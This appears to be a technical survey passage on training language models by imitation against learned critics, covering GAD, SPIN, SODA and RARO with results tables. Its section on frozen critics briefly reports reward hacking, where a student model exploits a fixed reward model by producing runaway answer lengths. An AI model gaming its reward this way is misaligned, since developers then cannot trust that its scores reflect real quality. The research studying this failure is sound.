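GUITAR can also restart the learner in states that the learner can reach by itself. In one test, a barrier blocked the expert's route through an ant maze, and GUITAR was the only interactive method that found another way to the goal. In another, the learner's robot had different limb lengths from the expert's. FILTER could not run because the learner's body did not fit the expert's positions, while GUITAR learned faster than the standard method. But the restart states in these tests came from the best policy the learner could play,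 which a designer would not normally have. A more realistic source is a large set of recordings of mediocre behavior by a robot with the same build as the learner's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that such recordings can help if there are enough of them and they cover the states that the best available policy would visit.

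## Language models trained against a learned critic

Text generation closely fits the decision process of the earlier sections. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token. The demonstrations are answers written by people or by a stronger model, called the teacher. The policy player is the language model. It can continue from any prefix of these answers, whereas a robot cannot be restarted in the middle of a backflip. The reward player is a critic, often a copy of the same model with a new output layer that returns a score r instead of next-token probabilities.

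Most critics score only finished answers. For prompts x and answers y, the payoff is

E_teacher[ r(x, y) ] − E_model[ r(x, y) ]

with the same prompts in both averages. The environment is fully known here, but the policy player still needs reinforcement learning, because a token is a discrete choice and the critic's gradient can't pass through it. The systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and makes the above-average answers more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model and takes the place of the entropy bonus.

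### When the critic stops answering

Developers often train a language model by collecting human judgements of which of two answers is better, training a reward model to predict those judgements, freezing it, and running reinforcement learning on its scores. The reward player then moves once, while the policy player moves thousands of times. In the two-route game, if the reward player sets w_B = 1 and never changes it, the learner takes the bridge every day. A language model can similarly drift towards anything the frozen reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

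Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen critic with one that kept training alongside the student model. The students learned to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its answers. In the frozen version, the researchers trained the student to imitate the answers for one epoch, trained a critic for two epochs to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and then used that critic as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. When the critic kept training, no such runaway growth in length appeared over thousands of steps. This is a single comparison, and a critic can easily learn to detect excessive length once long answers appear in its training data.

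### Why the critic might be redundant

A moving critic fixes a problem that cloning doesn't have, so using one needs another justification. With deterministic transitions, the entropy-regularised game and maximum likelihood agree on any dataset. Language models meet this condition because appending a token is deterministic. Random variation in the choice of prompts cancels because the demonstrator and the policy answer the same ones. If the reward class consists of the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, the game returns the cloned policy.

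Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove a related result for preference data in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). If the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, fitting a reward and then running entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly. They also argue more generally that going through a reward can lose information but can't add any, because the reward model learns only from the data and the language model's own samples contain no new human judgements.

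Similar reasoning applies to SPIN, an early method for learning from demonstrations, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). SPIN makes the recorded answer more likely and the model's own answer less likely. With a linear loss, the second part has no effect on average, which leaves only cloning of the recorded answers and some sampling noise. For example, suppose a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. With respect to p, the slope of ln p is 1/p and the slope of ln(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), so their average over the model's own samples is p/p − (1 − p)/(1 − p) = 0.

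SPIN uses a nonlinear loss, which the theorem doesn't cover, but it did well in practice. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its first round matched direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained on 62,000 new examples, and its second round beat DPO on most datasets. DPO fits a policy directly to pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues cite SPIN and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) among several studies in which interactive training beat ordinary cloning.

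### Judging can be easier than generating

The usual argument for interaction is that the learner finds out how to recover from its own mistakes, as a driver does by steering back after drifting onto the verge. That argument is weaker for text, because a model can't delete a bad token once it has written it. Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that for many tasks a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. For example, checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy that produces one has to choose the right direction at every junction.

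If the reward is simple, a modest dataset may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while cloning or DPO searches all policies. The reward class is again restricted, but implicitly, because training tends to find simple functions first even if the reward network is as large as the policy.

The experiments used human preferences to train Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The offline version ran DPO on the human data. The online version trained a reward model on the same data, sampled 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO with the best- and worst-scoring summaries as the pair. Both started from the same model and used the same optimiser and settings. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. This lead stayed roughly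 constant when the dataset shrank.

Nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling barely helped, so the amount of self-generated text doesn't explain the lead. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

Two further tests made judging about as hard as generating. In one, the summaries had only two words, and the online version's lead fell to at most about one point. In the other, the lead disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge had to know and so could have written just as easily. The first test is weaker evidence because two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement.

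All of this evidence concerns preferences and a reward model trained once. It supports learning a reward model before a policy, but it doesn't test whether the reward model should keep being updated as the policy trains, or whether the same advantage appears with demonstrations.

### Distilling a model from its answers

Ye and colleagues' method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), does use demonstrations. A developer who can reach the teacher only through its text output can't match its token probabilities, so the standard approach is to clone the answers. GAD adds a critic D, which maximises

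E[ ln σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) ) ], where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

When the two scores are close, the slope of ln σ is about 1/2, so the critic moves in the same direction as the original reward player. The slope falls towards zero as the difference grows, which limits the benefit of inflating the scores. The student maximises its own score D instead of minimising the whole expression, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

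Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the best critic for a fixed student. Its score for an answer is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Once the student matches the teacher, the critic therefore gives every answer to a prompt the same score, as in GAIL, and can't be used to train a second model.

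The table gives GAD's results on held-out chat prompts. GPT-4o rated each answer and a reference answer out of 10. The score is the answer's percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means equal quality. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Cloning | GAD | Tokens per answer, cloning | Tokens per answer, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
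| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a rise from 49.2 to 50.8 means the student's score went from about 7.7 to about 8.3. On three other sets of prompts, cloning often barely helped or did harm, while GAD improved every student. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

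GAD's answers were 13% to 38% longer than those of the cloned students, and GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail among the criteria, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. Ye and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable answer length. The moving critic evidently keeps answer length from growing out of control, but it doesn't make the student match the teacher's length.

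GAD's results depended on the balance between the student and the critic. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7 when the student had no initial epoch of cloning, and to 49.0, slightly below plain cloning, when the critic had no warm-up. A critic larger than the student made the results slightly worse.

### Keeping the critic steady

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, retrained GAD and scored it with three other judges. They also tested a change to how the critic is trained. GAD trains the critic only on the latest student's answers, so the critic can lose its ability to detect a flaw that the student has stopped showing but may show again. In the modified version, half of each critic batch comes from a store of recent comparisons, while the student still trains only on fresh answers. The scores below are averages over four sets of prompts.

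| Student | Judge | Cloning | GAD | GAD with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD's lead over cloning ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. Stored answers add another one to two points.

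Ma and colleagues give a small example of how the store of recent student answers affects the critic. The teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the reverse. The best critic scores A above B by ln 16, or 2.77. If half the student answers in the batch come from recent students who gave A and B equally often, the difference falls to 2.01. The critic still ranks A above B but reacts less to the current student. The store covers only about 16 steps of a 748-step run, so it damps changes in the critic but is far from the average of all past policies that the no-regret argument uses.

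In one run, the number of times the critic's accuracy on new answers fell below chance dropped from six to one. The same measurements show that GAD was far from equilibrium. Its critic ranked the teacher's answer first in 89% of new pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected if the student matched the teacher. A judge may give the students and the teacher similar marks, but they remain easy to tell apart, so a guarantee that assumes the game is nearly solved provides little information about these students.

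*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness. GRPO learns only from differences among the scores of the student's own answers, while the critic's loss falls as it scores the teacher's answer further above the student's. If the teacher's answer scores 2, the critic's loss is 0.127 when two student answers both score 0, and 0.181 when they score −1 and 1. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of GAD's groups had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread.

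The remedy adds a penalty that pushes each group's scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution, then widens the differences between scores before the policy step. The share of groups with nearly equal scores fell below 2%, and Cui and colleagues report consistent gains over GAD. The penalty spreads the scores even when the answers are equally good, so some of the resulting ranking may be noise.

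Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed the moving critic. They sampled one answer per prompt from the student before any training. After a short round of cloning, they ran DPO with the teacher's answer as the better one and the student's old answer as the worse one. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, while training ten times faster and using 27% less memory. It also avoids the runaway seen with a frozen critic, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and the student never searches for high scores. There is therefore little evidence that the reward player has to keep moving when the task is to imitate chat answers.

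### Learning to reason from answers alone

The case for the game is stronger when the demonstrations leave out the reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model to reason before it answers, using only questions and expert answers. Cloning would require the probability of the expert's answer, which is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. That sum is too large to compute, so maximum likelihood is no longer a practical substitute for the game, even though the two are equivalent.

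A critic that scores answers doesn't need the sum. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. The likelihood of the expert's answers then increases in the direction

(1/β) · ( E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r] )

This is the maximum entropy update again, and it requires only samples from the policy.

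The method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever its confidence is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The two rewards add up to 1 when the critic picks an answer and 1.15 when it declares a tie, so this game isn't zero-sum either.

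The tests used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model writes an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems, and the third task is writing poems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's for the third. "Answer probability" is reinforcement learning with a reward based on how likely the expert's answer is after the model's own reasoning.

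| Task and parameters | Before training | Cloning | Repeated DPO | Answer probability | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 34.2 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

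The comparison with cloning is not quite fair, because the cloned model learns to answer without reasoning. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens of reasoning, less than the cloned model, and 61.3% when allowed 4,096. The model trained with the answer-probability method also reasons, so RARO's lead of 3.6 to 8.2 points over it on DeepMath is better evidence that the critic helps.

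The older argument for interaction also applies again when models reason, because a model that can't delete a token can still reject an attempt and start another. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, the trained model tried 19 wrong expressions before it reached 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The demonstrations contained no failed attempts, so cloning could not have taught the model to continue after one.

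The critic is also useful after training. When it judged a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each question, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose to 68.4%. A model trained with an answer checker reached 76.9% with 16 attempts, but in that case the checker picked out the correct answers.

RARO needed several precautions to train at all. The table shows the smallest model's DeepMath accuracy when Cai and colleagues removed one precaution at a time.

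| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9 |
| No store of past answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9, so the first two differences could be chance. Half of the critic's examples come from the store, which draws on all past policies. Without the store, the policy cycled through a set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting, and after about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing widely. Eventually the critic labeled everything a tie. Christiano warned about this failure in his Arbital post and suggested nearly the same cure. A critic that didn't reason also ended up labeling everything a tie, which gives the policy no signal to learn from.

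Poetry training still oscillated with all the precautions, although the trend was upwards. The poetry evidence comes from 256 test poems and a single judge, GPT-5, which also wrote the prompts. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with an answer checker, and on Countdown RARO needed more steps to reach a similar score. Cai and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one with both RARO and the answer checker.
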